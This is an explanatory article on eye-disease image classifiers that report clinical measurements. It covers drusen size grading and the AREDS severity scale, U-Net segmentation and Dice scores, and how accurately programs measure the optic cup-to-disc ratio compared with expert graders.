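# Medical image classifiers that report clinical measurements: segmenting drusen, lesions and the optic cup

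## The eye diseases, the markers and the ways to build a classifier

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of the body and returns a diagnosis or a grade of severity. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of pictures labelled by experts. The most common kind goes straight from the picture to the answer, and its intermediate steps don't correspond to anything a doctor would name. Another kind works more like a clinician. It first outlines the deposits, lesions or anatomy in the picture, then turns the outlines into measurements that clinicians already use, and either bases its diagnosis on those measurements or reports them beside it. Developers of these systems commonly argue that this lets doctors see the reasons for a diagnosis, find the source of a mistake, and have better grounds for trusting the program.

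Most of this work concerns the eye, which ophthalmologists photograph routinely. They grade several common eye diseases by features that a person can point to and sometimes measure.

### The pictures and the markers

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It shows the retina, the eye's light-sensitive lining, from the front, including the blood vessels, the macula (the small central area responsible for sharp vision) and the optic disc (the pale round patch where the nerve fibres leave for the brain). It can also show deposits, bleeding and areas of dead tissue. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section, so a clinician can judge the volume of a deposit or see fluid inside and beneath the retina, as Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara explain in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026). Screening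 programmes still rely mainly on photographs because they are cheap and widely available, according to *Weakly-supervised detection of AMD-related lesions in color fundus images* by Morano, Hervella and colleagues (2022).

Clinicians judge disease by markers, which are visible or measurable signs. Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) is a disease of the macula, the central part of the retina, and takes away the vision needed for reading and recognising faces. Its main marker is drusen, yellowish deposits under the retina. Specialists classify drusen by diameter as small (less than 63 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre), medium (63 to 125) or large (125 or more), though sources differ on where a druse of exactly 125 belongs. *Early Stages of Age-Related Macular Degeneration* describes an older grading system from Wisconsin with the same limits, in which graders judged size against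 standard circles. The other early marker is pigment abnormality, patches of the macula that have turned darker or paler than normal.

Morano and colleagues summarise the staging that an expert committee agreed in 2013. An eye with only small drusen shows normal ageing. Medium drusen without pigment abnormalities mean early AMD, and large drusen or pigment abnormalities mean intermediate AMD. Late AMD takes two forms: geographic atrophy, in which areas of retina waste away, and neovascular AMD, in which abnormal new vessels grow and leak. The *Japanese clinical guidelines for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* use the same drusen size cut-offs, 63 and 125 micrometres. *Characteristics of intermediate age-related macular degeneration with hyperreflective foci* points out that the classification used in the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS), a large American trial of vitamin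 and mineral supplements, is also based on the total area of the drusen, which the committee's staging ignores. A program that outlines every druse perfectly could therefore grade the same eye differently depending on the scale.

Human graders do not agree perfectly on these markers either. In *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model Incorporating Reticular Pseudodrusen*, graders initially agreed about large drusen 89% of the time and about pigment abnormalities 83% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for large drusen and 0.65 for pigment abnormalities. This matters for every study of accuracy because the diagnosis or measurement that researchers treat as correct (the reference standard) usually comes from graders like these.

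Glaucoma is a group of diseases that gradually destroy the optic nerve. The optic disc has a hollow in the middle, called the cup, surrounded by a rim of nerve tissue. As nerve fibres die, the rim thins and the cup grows. Clinicians measure this with the vertical cup-to-disc ratio (VCDR), the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. A cup 0.9 millimetres high in a disc 1.8 millimetres high gives a ratio of 0.5. Healthy discs vary a good deal in size and shape, so the ratio needs careful interpretation. Oladele and colleagues stress that programs working from photographs find people who may have glaucoma. Diagnosis also draws on eye pressure, a visual field test, OCT and an examination.

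Clinicians grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the vessels of the retina, by which lesions are present rather than by a single ratio. Mild disease shows only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the smallest vessels. Moderate and severe disease add haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels), cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches) and veins with a beaded outline. New vessels grow in the proliferative stage, which is the most advanced. Microaneurysms decide the earliest grade, but they are among the hardest lesions for a program to find because they are small, faint and few.

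### From markers to a grade: one patient scored

A clinical scale is a fixed rule for turning markers into a grade. The AREDS simplified severity scale, from the supplement trial, predicts the risk of late AMD. *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the current standard of care for diagnosing AMD and judging the risk that it will progress.

*A simplified severity scale for age-related macular degeneration* (Ferris, Davis and colleagues, 2005) gives each eye one point if it has at least one large druse and one point if it has any pigment abnormality. The grader adds up the points for both eyes. If neither eye has large drusen but both have medium ones, that counts as one point for the person. The risk of developing late AMD in at least one eye within five years is about 0.5% for a total of 0, 3% for 1, 12% for 2, 25% for 3 and 50% for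 4. The 125-micrometre threshold for large drusen is roughly the width of a large vein at the edge of the optic disc, so graders can judge the size of drusen against the vein in the same photograph.

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has a largest druse of 140 micrometres and a dark clump of pigment in her right eye. In her left eye, the largest druse measures 90 micrometres and the pigment looks normal.

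1. Right eye, drusen: 140 is above the limit of 125, so 1 point.
2. Right eye, pigment: abnormal, so 1 point.
3. Left eye, drusen: 90 is medium, so 0 points. The exception for medium drusen does not apply, because she has a large druse in the other eye.
4. Left eye, pigment: normal, so 0 points.
5. Total: 2 points, a five-year risk of about 12%.

Suppose that a program measures the left druse at 130 instead of 90. The total becomes 3 and the stated risk doubles to 25%. Suppose instead that it measures the left druse correctly but the right one at 120. She then appears to have no large drusen, so the exception applies, her medium drusen earn one point, and the total is still 2. Anyone who checks only the final grades will miss this error because the grade is still correct.

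The scale also discards a lot of detail. For example, it gives one large druse as many points as thirty. Researchers have since updated it, and *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model* describes its patients using a version that also records reticular pseudodrusen, a different type of deposit.

### How a network draws an outline

A program has to find a druse's edge before it can measure the druse. Segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to a structure or lesion type, and the resulting map of labelled pixels is called a mask. The usual starting point is U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images of cells and nerve tissue.

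The first half of U-Net, the encoder, passes small filters over the picture, each tuned to a local pattern such as an edge or a spot. It then shrinks the result by keeping only the strongest response in every two-by-two block of pixels, and repeats both steps several times. By the end, each remaining cell summarises a large patch of the original. This gives the network context, such as whether a yellow spot lies in the macula or beside the disc, but loses precision about where the spot ends. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result step by step back towards the size of the picture. At each size, a skip connection copies the encoder's more detailed maps to the decoder, which combines them with its own to recover the fine edges. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) cites an experiment in which a variant of U-Net did better on new images when trained with skip connections than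 without them.

The final layer gives every pixel a probability for each possible label. Training compares these probabilities with a mask drawn by a person and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

loss = − Σ w(x) · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label at pixel x, w(x) is a weight, and the sum runs over all pixels. If a pixel belongs to a druse, it adds about 0.1 to the loss when the network gives "druse" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the filters to reduce the total loss.

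Ronneberger and colleagues used the weights to help the network separate touching objects. A background pixel one pixel away from each of two neighbouring cells gets an extra weight of about 9, while one ten pixels from each gets almost none, so training heavily penalizes the network for closing a narrow gap. Merging neighbouring objects would also distort measurements in an eye. Two neighbouring drusen of 80 micrometres each are medium, but if the network fuses them into one blob of 160, the patient is recorded as having a large druse and gets an extra point on the scale.

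Training masks take a lot of work because someone has to trace every lesion by hand. Ronneberger and colleagues had only 30 annotated images for one of their tasks, so they made more training examples by randomly warping those images as if the tissue were elastic.

### How researchers score the results

The Dice score is the usual measure for masks. It is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. If an expert's mask covers 100 pixels, the network's covers 120 and they share 88, the score is 2 × 88 / 220, or 0.8.

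A high Dice score does not guarantee a correct marker. For example, in an optic disc 200 pixels high, an expert might draw a cup 120 pixels high and the network one 140 pixels high, with the same centre and width. The Dice score for the cup would be 0.92, but the network's VCDR would be 0.70 instead of the expert's 0.60.

Diagnoses need other measures, such as sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a classifier flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. The classifier gives each case a score, and both measures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as disease. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for random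 guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

A single performance figure can be misleading. *DeepSeeNet* (Peng, Dharssi and colleagues, 2018) tested a program on 900 photographs, 51 of which showed late AMD. The program's accuracy for late AMD was 96.7%, but never reporting late AMD would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The program's AUC was 0.97, but its sensitivity was only 0.627, so it missed more than a third of the cases. Retinal specialists reached a sensitivity of 0.801.

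### Five ways to build the classifier

The designs differ in what they show a clinician. They also differ, less obviously, in whether they must compute the diagnosis from what they show.

| Design | What a clinician can inspect | Must the diagnosis pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier with a heat map | An overlay of the influential areas | No |
| Mask, then classifier | The outlined structures | Yes, unless the classifier also receives the image |
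| Mask, then numbers, then a rule or small model | The outlines, the numbers and the rule | Yes |
| One network trained on both tasks | A mask or lesion maps | Only if the network's wiring forces it |
| Predicted marker grades with no mask | The grades and the rule, but no outlines | Yes |

A direct classifier goes from the image to a diagnosis with no named intermediate result. The usual remedy is a heat map, an overlay computed afterwards to show which pixels influenced the diagnosis. Morano and colleagues describe the common methods. In class activation mapping, the network's last set of filters produces a stack of coarse maps. The network averages each map into a single number, then adds up these numbers with learned weights to get its score for AMD. Adding up the maps with the same weights gives a picture whose brightest areas contributed most to the score. This method works only on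 networks that end in this way. Grad-CAM, which works on a wider range of networks, takes its weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each map changed slightly.

A heat-map overlay marks a place without identifying what is there, so a bright patch could mean drusen, atrophy or a smudge on the lens. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SAIL* that heat maps on OCT are often diffuse, ignore the layers of the retina or follow artefacts such as shadows. Oladele and colleagues criticise researchers for often judging these overlays by whether they look plausible, without testing whether they show what drove the classifier's answer.

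A two-stage system first produces a mask or measurements, then classifies from them. In one version, a second network receives the mask instead of the image, as in a well-known system for OCT scans from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital. Anything missing from the mask cannot directly affect the diagnosis. But because the second stage is still a neural network, a clinician can check the mask but not how the network derived the diagnosis from it.

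Many systems also give the classifier the image itself. *SegImgNet* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has separate branches for the photograph and the mask. On a set of glaucoma photographs, the full system reached an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.984 without the mask branch and 0.955 without the photograph branch. The photograph evidently supplied nearly all the information the task required. In a system like this, a convincing mask shown with the answer is therefore weak evidence of how the system reached it.

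Arithmetic can replace the second network. Software measures the widest druse, or divides the height of the cup by the height of the disc, and then applies a published scale or a small statistical model with a few weights. A clinician with the mask and a ruler could repeat the calculation. This method loses information, because two scans with quite different patterns of fluid can have the same fluid volume. Chang and colleagues note that similar earlier OCT systems, built on hand-designed features, compressed the layout of the scan into summary figures.

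Training one network on both segmentation and diagnosis can mean very different things, and it isn't always a compromise between these designs. Chang and colleagues first train a U-Net to segment the layers of the retina. To get better heat maps, they then attach a classifier that uses a blend of the encoder's and decoder's internal features, and train the whole network on diagnoses. The classifier doesn't diagnose from a mask, and the second round of training has no explicit penalty if the features stop matching the anatomy.

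Morano and colleagues' network produces one map for each of nine categories, including drusen, atrophy and haemorrhage, and takes the highest value in each map as the evidence for that lesion. It computes the diagnosis from those nine values alone, either with learned weights or by picking the largest. Training requires only a list of the lesions in each picture, not their outlines. The maps are about 45 cells across the width of a photograph, so they can show roughly where drusen lie but are too coarse to measure them.

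DeepSeeNet, which Peng and colleagues tested, does not use masks. One network grades the drusen in each eye as small or none, medium, or large. A second network reports whether there is any pigment abnormality, and a third whether there is late AMD. A fixed rule then computes the AREDS score, which Peng and colleagues extend with a score of 5 for late AMD in either eye. *Predicting risk of late age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* describes an offshoot that feeds the predicted grades into a Cox model, a standard statistical formula for the chance of an event over time, which can also include age and smoking. Such systems closely resemble concept bottleneck models, which predict named, human-understandable features and compute their answer only from them. A clinician can read that the right eye has large drusen and can check the addition, but has no outline showing which spots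 led to that grade. Each grade comes from a direct classifier, so the grading step is still opaque.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Peng and colleagues argue that their design gives an ophthalmologist an interpretable result to inspect, instead of a score from a "black box". They also suggest that such efforts may make doctors and patients more willing to accept these programs. Such arguments combine several claims that could be true or false independently.

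Calling a system transparent implies that the measurements on the screen accurately show how it reached its diagnosis. The measurements therefore have to be correct, which researchers can test against expert graders, and the diagnosis has to depend on them. Some systems have an architecture that guarantees this dependence. For others, someone has to change a measurement, or hide part of the image, and see whether the diagnosis changes. An accurate diagnosis is not evidence that the measurements are correct or that the system used them, as the patient with the mismeasured right eye showed.

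The claim about error analysis is that when a diagnosis is wrong, someone can find the step that failed and fix the diagnosis by correcting that step. DeepSeeNet offers a small example. Peng and colleagues examined the patients whom the program had wrongly placed in the late AMD group. Only the network for late AMD can produce a score of 5, so the error must have come from that network. Finding out why it failed took more work. Half of these patients had atrophy away from the centre of the macula, which the study's definition of late AMD left out, and in a quarter digital artefacts hid the centre. Locating a fault is therefore easier than explaining it, and neither shows that a clinician who corrected the faulty grade would get the right diagnosis. Testing that requires an experiment in which people make the corrections and the system recalculates the diagnosis.

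If clinicians' trust is better founded, they should follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Testing the software alone cannot show whether they do, so the evidence has to come from reader studies, in which clinicians assess the same cases with and without the system's help. Even if clinicians improve on average, they may still overrule the system when it is right. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of 24 clinicians graded the severity of AMD more accurately with DeepSeeNet's help than without it. But for 19 of the 24, the program alone scored higher than the clinician and the program together, so these clinicians must often have rejected correct grades. The study compared only help with no help, so it cannot show whether the intermediate grades helped more than a final score alone would have.

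## Measuring the optic cup and disc: agreement with expert graders

The vertical cup-to-disc ratio is a convenient first test of whether a program's measurements are correct. Calculating it takes only outlines of the cup and disc and one division, and specialists have already drawn those outlines in several public sets of photographs.

### From photograph to ratio

The disc fills only a small part of a fundus photograph, so a program has to find it first. Older programs looked for a bright, roughly circular patch. Barkana (2026), in *Optic Disc Segmentation in Fundus Images*, notes that bright lesions can fool a search for brightness, and that wasted tissue around the disc can upset a search for circles. Current programs usually leave the search to a neural network. Kim, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Those at Risk of Glaucoma*, tested a typical sequence on 1,099 photographs:

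1. Find the disc. One network proposes possible discs, each with a box around it and a probability, and the program keeps the most probable.
2. Crop the photograph to a square twice as wide as the longer side of the box. Kim and colleagues also tried tighter crops, which gave slightly worse outlines of the disc.
3. Segment the crop. One network outlines the disc and another outlines the cup.
4. Clean the outlines. Many programs keep only the largest blob or fit an ellipse to it. Kim and colleagues instead had each network combine three masks, made at different scales, to suppress stray blobs.
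5. Measure.

If the first step misses the disc, no later step can recover it. Published tests often make this step easy or leave it out. *Optic disc and cup segmentation using Vision Mamba UNet* (Cai, Hou and Mo, 2026), for example, used already cropped images for three of its four datasets. Fitting an ellipse smooths away the jagged edges that vessels cause, but it also smooths away a real notch in the rim.

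The measurements themselves are simple:

VCDR = height of cup / height of disc

horizontal ratio = width of cup / width of disc

area ratio = pixels in cup / pixels in disc

rim-to-disc area ratio = pixels in rim / pixels in disc

rim width at angle θ = disc radius at θ − cup radius at θ

The VCDR and the cup-to-disc area ratio are on different scales. If the cup and disc have the same shape, the area ratio is the square of the VCDR, so a VCDR of 0.60 corresponds to an area ratio of 0.36. The 12-year-olds in *Optic disc parameters and associations with early life exposures* had a mean area ratio of 0.21, which would be a VCDR of about 0.46. The two area measures carry the same information because the cup and the rim together make up the disc, and Kim and colleagues report the same average error, 0.0376, for both.

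Even "height" has more than one definition. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated vertical cup-to-disc ratio determination from fundus images for glaucoma detection*, draw a box around the cup and another around the disc, and use the heights of the boxes. *Polar-domain Segmentation of Peripapillary Atrophy and Optic Disc* (2026) calculates the disc's height by summing the distances from its centre to its edge, straight up and straight down. The two methods give the same height for an upright oval but different heights for a tilted one.

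Under the ISNT rule, the rim in a healthy eye should be widest at the bottom (inferior), then at the top (superior), then on the side towards the nose (nasal), and narrowest on the side towards the temple (temporal). A program can check this by averaging the rim widths within each of these four sectors. Kim and colleagues measured the rim at every degree around the disc but left the rule for later work.

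### Why the cup is harder than the disc

The disc differs in colour from the retina around it, so its edge is usually easy to see. The cup is a hollow in the disc, and its edge is where the surface starts to slope down. A single photograph does not record depth, so graders have to infer the cup's edge from other signs. In *A Population-based survey of the prevalence and types of glaucoma in Nigeria*, graders looked for places where blood vessels changed direction as they dipped into the cup. They did not use the paleness of the disc because it gave little indication of where the cup's edge was.

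The vessels that help a grader find the cup's edge can also make automated segmentation harder. In *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026), a network reached a Dice score of 0.901 for the disc and 0.864 for the cup, but its outline of the cup was visibly jagged. The paper attributes this mainly to the dense vessels that cross the cup.

Part of the gap arises because the same contour error lowers the Dice score more for a smaller object. If a program draws a circular disc of radius 100 pixels four pixels too large all round, the Dice score is 0.96. For a cup of radius 60, the same error gives a score of 0.94. But the cup's contour is usually further off in pixels as well. Cai and colleagues measured how far apart the program's and the experts' contours were where they differed most, ignoring the most extreme 5%. On the REFUGE photographs,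 which researchers released for a public contest, the distance was 3.6 pixels for the disc and 6.9 for the cup. The distance was also larger for the cup in two other datasets, but in the fourth, ORIGA, it was 27 pixels for the disc and 9 for the cup.

### Dice scores on the public datasets

Three recent systems are fairly representative of current results. Cai and colleagues added a module that emphasises edges to a U-Net-like network. *FunduSegmenter* (Zhao, Mookiah and Trucco, 2025) adapted RETFound, which is a foundation model. Developers train such large networks once on unlabelled data and then adapt them to particular tasks. *OD/OC-semantic FPN* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used filters shaped like long strips, partly because discs and cups are often taller than wide or wider than tall. All three teams trained and tested their systems on separate photographs from the same dataset.

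| Dataset | Cai and colleagues, disc / cup | Zhao and colleagues, disc / cup | Liu and colleagues, cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drishti-GS (India) | 0.977 / 0.900 | 0.973 / 0.909 | 0.933 |
| RIM-ONE-r3 (Spain) | 0.973 / 0.894 | 0.958 / 0.848 | 0.855 |
| REFUGE (China) | 0.969 / 0.875 | 0.936 / 0.858 | 0.922 |
| ORIGA (Singapore) | 0.952 / 0.879 | not tested | 0.932 |

The table leaves out Liu and colleagues' disc scores because their "disc" appears to be only the ring around the cup, which is harder to match than the whole disc.

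These figures are a poor basis for ranking the systems because the test sets differ. On RIM-ONE-r3, Cai and colleagues tested on 32 photographs, Zhao and colleagues on 60 and Liu and colleagues on 24. The reference outlines can also differ, even when the photographs are the same. Four experts outlined each Drishti-GS training photograph, and the position of the reference edge depends on how their outlines are merged. Zhao and colleagues counted a pixel as cup if three experts agreed. They point out that an earlier benchmark required all four to agree, which sometimes produced very small masks. Liu and colleagues describe averaging the experts' boundaries.

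### How a small contour error becomes a referral

Consider again an expert's disc 200 pixels high with a cup 120 pixels high, a ratio of 0.60. Suppose both are circular with the same centre. A program outlines the disc perfectly but puts the top edge of the cup eight pixels too high and the bottom edge eight pixels too low. The program's cup is therefore 136 pixels high, and its ratio is 0.68.

Kim and colleagues describe a ratio above 0.6 as cause for suspicion of glaucoma. By that rule the expert's measurement would not lead to further tests, and the program's would. (The threshold is not fixed. Cai and colleagues mention 0.5, and Gao and colleagues 0.7.)

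Again, the Dice score gives little warning:

| The program's cup, compared with the expert's | VCDR | Dice score for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Eight pixels too far at top and bottom, correct width | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Eight pixels too large all round | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Correct size, but eight pixels too high in the disc | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The cup in the last row has a lower Dice score than the one in the second row, yet its ratio is exactly right. But the program's rim is 32 pixels wide at the top and 48 at the bottom, while the expert's is 40 at both. The third row's Dice score of 0.88 is about what Cai and colleagues' system averages on REFUGE and ORIGA.

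Errors in the disc matter too. For small errors,

change in VCDR ≈ (error in cup height − VCDR × error in disc height) / disc height

If the cup and disc are both drawn too tall, the errors partly cancel, because a taller cup raises the ratio and a taller disc lowers it. For a cup 120 pixels tall and a disc 200 pixels tall, the correct ratio is 0.60. If both outlines are 16 pixels too tall, the ratio is 136 / 216, or 0.63. If the cup is 16 pixels too tall and the disc 16 pixels too short, it is 136 / 184, or 0.74. Two programs with equally accurate outlines can therefore report different ratios, depending on whether their cup and disc errors tend to go in the same direction.

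Studies that report the ratio itself are therefore more useful. Kim and colleagues found an average VCDR error of 0.045 over ten rounds of training and testing, with each photograph tested once. Gao and colleagues found 0.035 on REFUGE's 400 test photographs, after further training on other photographs from the same collection. *Nested Radially Monotone Polar Occupancy Estimation* (Goperma, Basnet and Zhao, 2026) reports errors of 0.046 to 0.053 for eight methods on 275 photographs from the same four sources as the training data. The error can be larger even when the outlines are good. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports an average error of 0.080 on Drishti-GS with a cup Dice score of 0.915.

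An average also hides the larger errors. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 0.045 would mean that about one eye in twenty was off by more than 0.11. An error that large hardly matters for someone whose true ratio is 0.3 or 0.9, but it can change whether someone near a threshold is referred, and many people are near one.

### New cameras, and cups that must stay inside the disc

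Performance usually drops when the photographs come from a hospital or camera that the network was not trained on, and the cup score falls most. Pretraining on a large set of photographs, which is meant to reduce this drop, was not enough to prevent it for the cup in one study. The study used RETFound, a foundation model trained on 904,170 unlabelled fundus photographs to reconstruct each one with three-quarters of it hidden. Zhao and colleagues kept RETFound fixed and trained small added modules to draw the outlines. When they trained versions of the system on RIM-ONE-r3 and parts of REFUGE and tested them on Drishti-GS, the disc score stayed between 0.946 and 0.958, but the cup score was only 0.72 to 0.74, compared with about 0.91 when the training photographs came from Drishti-GS. A rival method without a foundation model scored 0.84 for the cup in the same test.

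Goperma and colleagues tried to rule out impossible outlines. An ordinary segmentation network labels each pixel separately, so it can break the disc into islands or draw a cup that spills over the disc's edge. Their network works along rays from the centre of the crop. At each step outwards it can only lower the probability that a pixel belongs to the disc, which leaves one solid shape. It then multiplies this probability by a second number between 0 and 1 to get the probability for the cup:

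probability of cup = probability of disc × cup factor

If a pixel has a disc probability of 0.8 and a cup factor of 0.5, its cup probability is their product, 0.4. This product cannot exceed the disc probability, so any pixel that passes the cut-off for the cup also passes it for the disc.

The restriction made no difference on familiar photographs, where the method's error of 0.049 was ordinary. On 64 photographs from RIM-ONE, a source that none of the networks had been trained on, its error was 0.068, while the seven other methods had errors between 0.119 and 0.217. Goperma and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Requiring a solid shape, which removes islands, gave most of the benefit, cutting the error from 0.155 to 0.084. Forcing the cup inside the disc reduced it only to 0.079, and two further additions brought it to 0.068.

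They argue that keeping the cup inside the disc makes every prediction clinically meaningful, but their results on PAPILA, another unseen Spanish dataset, cast doubt on this. The average VCDR error there was lower than the rivals', but at 0.172 it was still large enough to turn a ratio of 0.5 into 0.67. The disc score was 0.944 and the cup score only 0.606. Someone looking at an obviously impossible outline can tell it is wrong, but they may not notice when a neat cup is in the wrong place.

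PAPILA should not have been an unusually messy test, either. Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), who created the dataset, report in *PAPILA* that the images came from one hospital and one model of camera, although Goperma and colleagues describe them as coming from six clinics with various cameras.

### How far human graders disagree

Whether an error of 0.045 is large depends on how well specialists agree with each other. Kovalyk and colleagues had two ophthalmologists, one with two years' experience and one with 27, outline the disc and cup in all 488 eyes in PAPILA. Their outlines had an average Dice score of 0.935 for the disc and 0.823 for the cup. Two years later, each outlined 30 of the eyes again. Their new cup outlines matched their own earlier ones (0.827 and 0.834) only slightly better than the two experts had matched each other. These figures may overstate how consistent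 experts are, because the team set minimum levels of agreement that the outlines generally had to meet.

The two ophthalmologists' area ratios were almost the same on average, but the differences for individual eyes had a standard deviation of 0.045. For an eye with a VCDR near 0.5, that means a spread of roughly 0.045 in the VCDR too. The programs' errors on familiar photographs are therefore about as large as the disagreement between two experts. On PAPILA, Goperma and colleagues' program outlined the disc about as well as a second expert would have, but it outlined the cup much worse than a second expert would have.

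Other studies found more disagreement. Six ophthalmologists outlined the photographs in the RIGA collection and then judged one another's work. According to Kim and colleagues, they accepted each other's outlines only about 64% of the time for the disc and 63% for the cup. In *An Automatic Image Processing System for Glaucoma Screening*, the two ophthalmologists out of six who agreed most often matched on all four measurements in only 242 of 550 photographs. For the RIGA photographs, Kim and colleagues used the disc outlines from one ophthalmologist and the cup outlines from another, choosing the person with the best agreement on each. The cup-to-disc ratio treated as correct therefore combines two doctors' outlines and may match neither doctor's own ratio.

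A photograph's brightness can change the cup-to-disc ratio that experts assign. In *The effect of photographic light brightness on cup to disc ratio grading*, nine glaucoma specialists graded dark, medium and bright photographs. The average ratio was 0.47 for the dark photographs and 0.53 for the bright ones, a difference larger than the average error of the better programs.

Gao and colleagues conclude that their program is more accurate than human observers. Its ratios had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference on REFUGE, whereas earlier studies had found correlations of about 0.75 between human graders. This comparison is unfair to the humans because REFUGE's reference is a majority vote among seven specialists, which removes much of each person's error. The correlation of 0.75 is between single graders, both of whom make such errors. A fairer test would compare the program and each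 specialist with the majority vote of the other specialists.

Correlation also does not measure consistent bias. Before the extra training on REFUGE, Gao and colleagues' program had a correlation of 0.85 with the reference but tended to report ratios that were too low. Multiplying every ratio by about 1.1 reduced the average error to 0.043 without changing the correlation. A clinic with a new camera could make the same correction if it had some photographs with reliable measurements.

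An OCT scan records depth, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as a grader looking at a photograph. Cazana, Böhringer and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of optic disc area measured by confocal scanning laser tomography*, explain that OCT uses the opening in Bruch's membrane, a thin layer beneath the retina, as the edge of the disc. A grader marks the edge visible in the photograph. The cup-to-disc ratios from a photograph and a scan can therefore differ even if nobody has made a mistake. Cazana and colleagues compared OCT with a laser scanner on which an operator draws the edge, so their study does not show how much OCT and photographs differ.

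### An exact ratio can still mislead

The health of the optic nerve depends on the rim, which the cup-to-disc ratio measures only indirectly. A large disc has more room in the middle, so it can have a large cup without having lost any nerve fibres. For example, a circular disc 1.8 millimetres across with a cup of 0.9 millimetres has a ratio of 0.50 and a rim area of about 1.9 square millimetres. A disc 2.2 millimetres across with the same rim area has a cup of 1.55 millimetres and a ratio of 0.71. Most thresholds would flag the second eye but not the first.

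Small discs cause the opposite problem. A disc 1.6 millimetres across with that same area of rim has a ratio of only 0.23. If glaucoma then raised the ratio to 0.50, the eye would have lost about a fifth of its rim but still look unremarkable. Healthy eyes vary in rim area, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a clinician needs to know the size of the disc as well as the ratio.

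The VCDR also depends on the rim's width in only two directions, up and down. Glaucoma can notch the rim at the lower outer edge, for example, without changing the height of the cup. The rim widths would reveal the notch, but programs measure them less reliably. Kim and colleagues' average error in the rim's width was about 22% of its true width, compared with 5% for the disc's radius. The rim's width is the disc's radius minus the cup's, so it takes on the errors of both and is smaller than the disc's radius. In the earlier example, an eight-pixel error is 8% of the disc's radius but 20% of the rim's width. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two sectors under the ISNT rule.

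Goperma and colleagues compared the whole pattern of rim widths around the disc with the experts' pattern. On familiar photographs, the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.70 for all eight methods. For their own method, it was 0.56 on RIM-ONE and 0.50 on PAPILA. Clinicians therefore have less reason to rely on this measurement, even though it is more informative about the nerve.

REFUGE allows a direct test of how well the ratio identifies glaucoma, because its diagnoses come from patients' clinical records. Gao and colleagues used the VCDR alone to separate the eyes with glaucoma from the rest. The specialists' own ratios gave an AUC of 0.947, so in about 5% of pairs of a glaucomatous and a healthy eye, the healthy eye had the higher ratio. The program's ratios gave 0.969, though the difference is uncertain because only 40 of the 400 test photographs were of eyes with glaucoma. Still, a program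 can depart from the experts' measurements without becoming worse at finding disease. Gao and colleagues also list signs of glaucoma that the ratio does not measure, such as bleeding at the disc and gaps in the nerve fibre layer. They could not test their program separately on the tilted discs common in short-sighted people, in which even experts struggle to find the cup.

### A number without an outline

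A network can also estimate the VCDR directly from the photograph, without outlining the cup and disc. Developers train this regression network to match graders' ratios as closely as possible on a set of photographs. This takes less labeling work, since a clinic's records may already contain the ratios and nobody has to trace any edges. Developers can calculate the average error the same way as for a segmentation program, and the output looks just as much like a clinical measurement.

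But the network doesn't have to locate the cup. It could rely partly on anything that correlates with a high ratio in the training photographs, including the brightness that influences human graders. A heat map could show that the network responded to the disc, but not where it placed the edge of the cup.

Gao and colleagues' boxes show where the program placed the top and bottom of the cup and disc, which is enough to check the VCDR but not the rim at other angles. With regression, a clinician who measures 0.60 and sees 0.68 cannot tell what went wrong. The program may have responded as if the cup were 136 pixels high instead of 120, or as if the disc were 176 pixels high instead of 200, or it may have responded to something other than their heights. The clinician can only measure the photograph again.

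## Measuring drusen and other lesions: counts, sizes and areas

An eye has one optic cup but can have hundreds of drusen. A program that measures drusen has to identify which pixels show them and which of those pixels belong to the same druse. Two programs that group the pixels differently can report different counts and sizes from almost identical masks.

### From a mask to a count

A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of being part of a druse. Software can turn these probabilities into measurements in five steps:

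1. Apply a threshold. Every pixel with a probability above 0.5, for example, counts as druse.
2. Group the pixels. Marked pixels that touch one another form one object, and the software treats each object as one druse.
3. Drop the specks. The software deletes objects below a minimum size, which are probably noise.
4. Convert pixels to micrometres. In *Automatic Drusen Quantification and Risk Assessment of Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, van Grinsven, Lechanteur and colleagues (2013) assumed that the centre of the macula lies 3,000 micrometres from the edge of the optic disc in every eye. If that distance spans 167 pixels, each pixel is 18 micrometres wide.
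5. Assign size classes. Van Grinsven and colleagues defined a druse's diameter as that of the smallest circle that encloses it, and used the usual limits of 63 and 125 micrometres.

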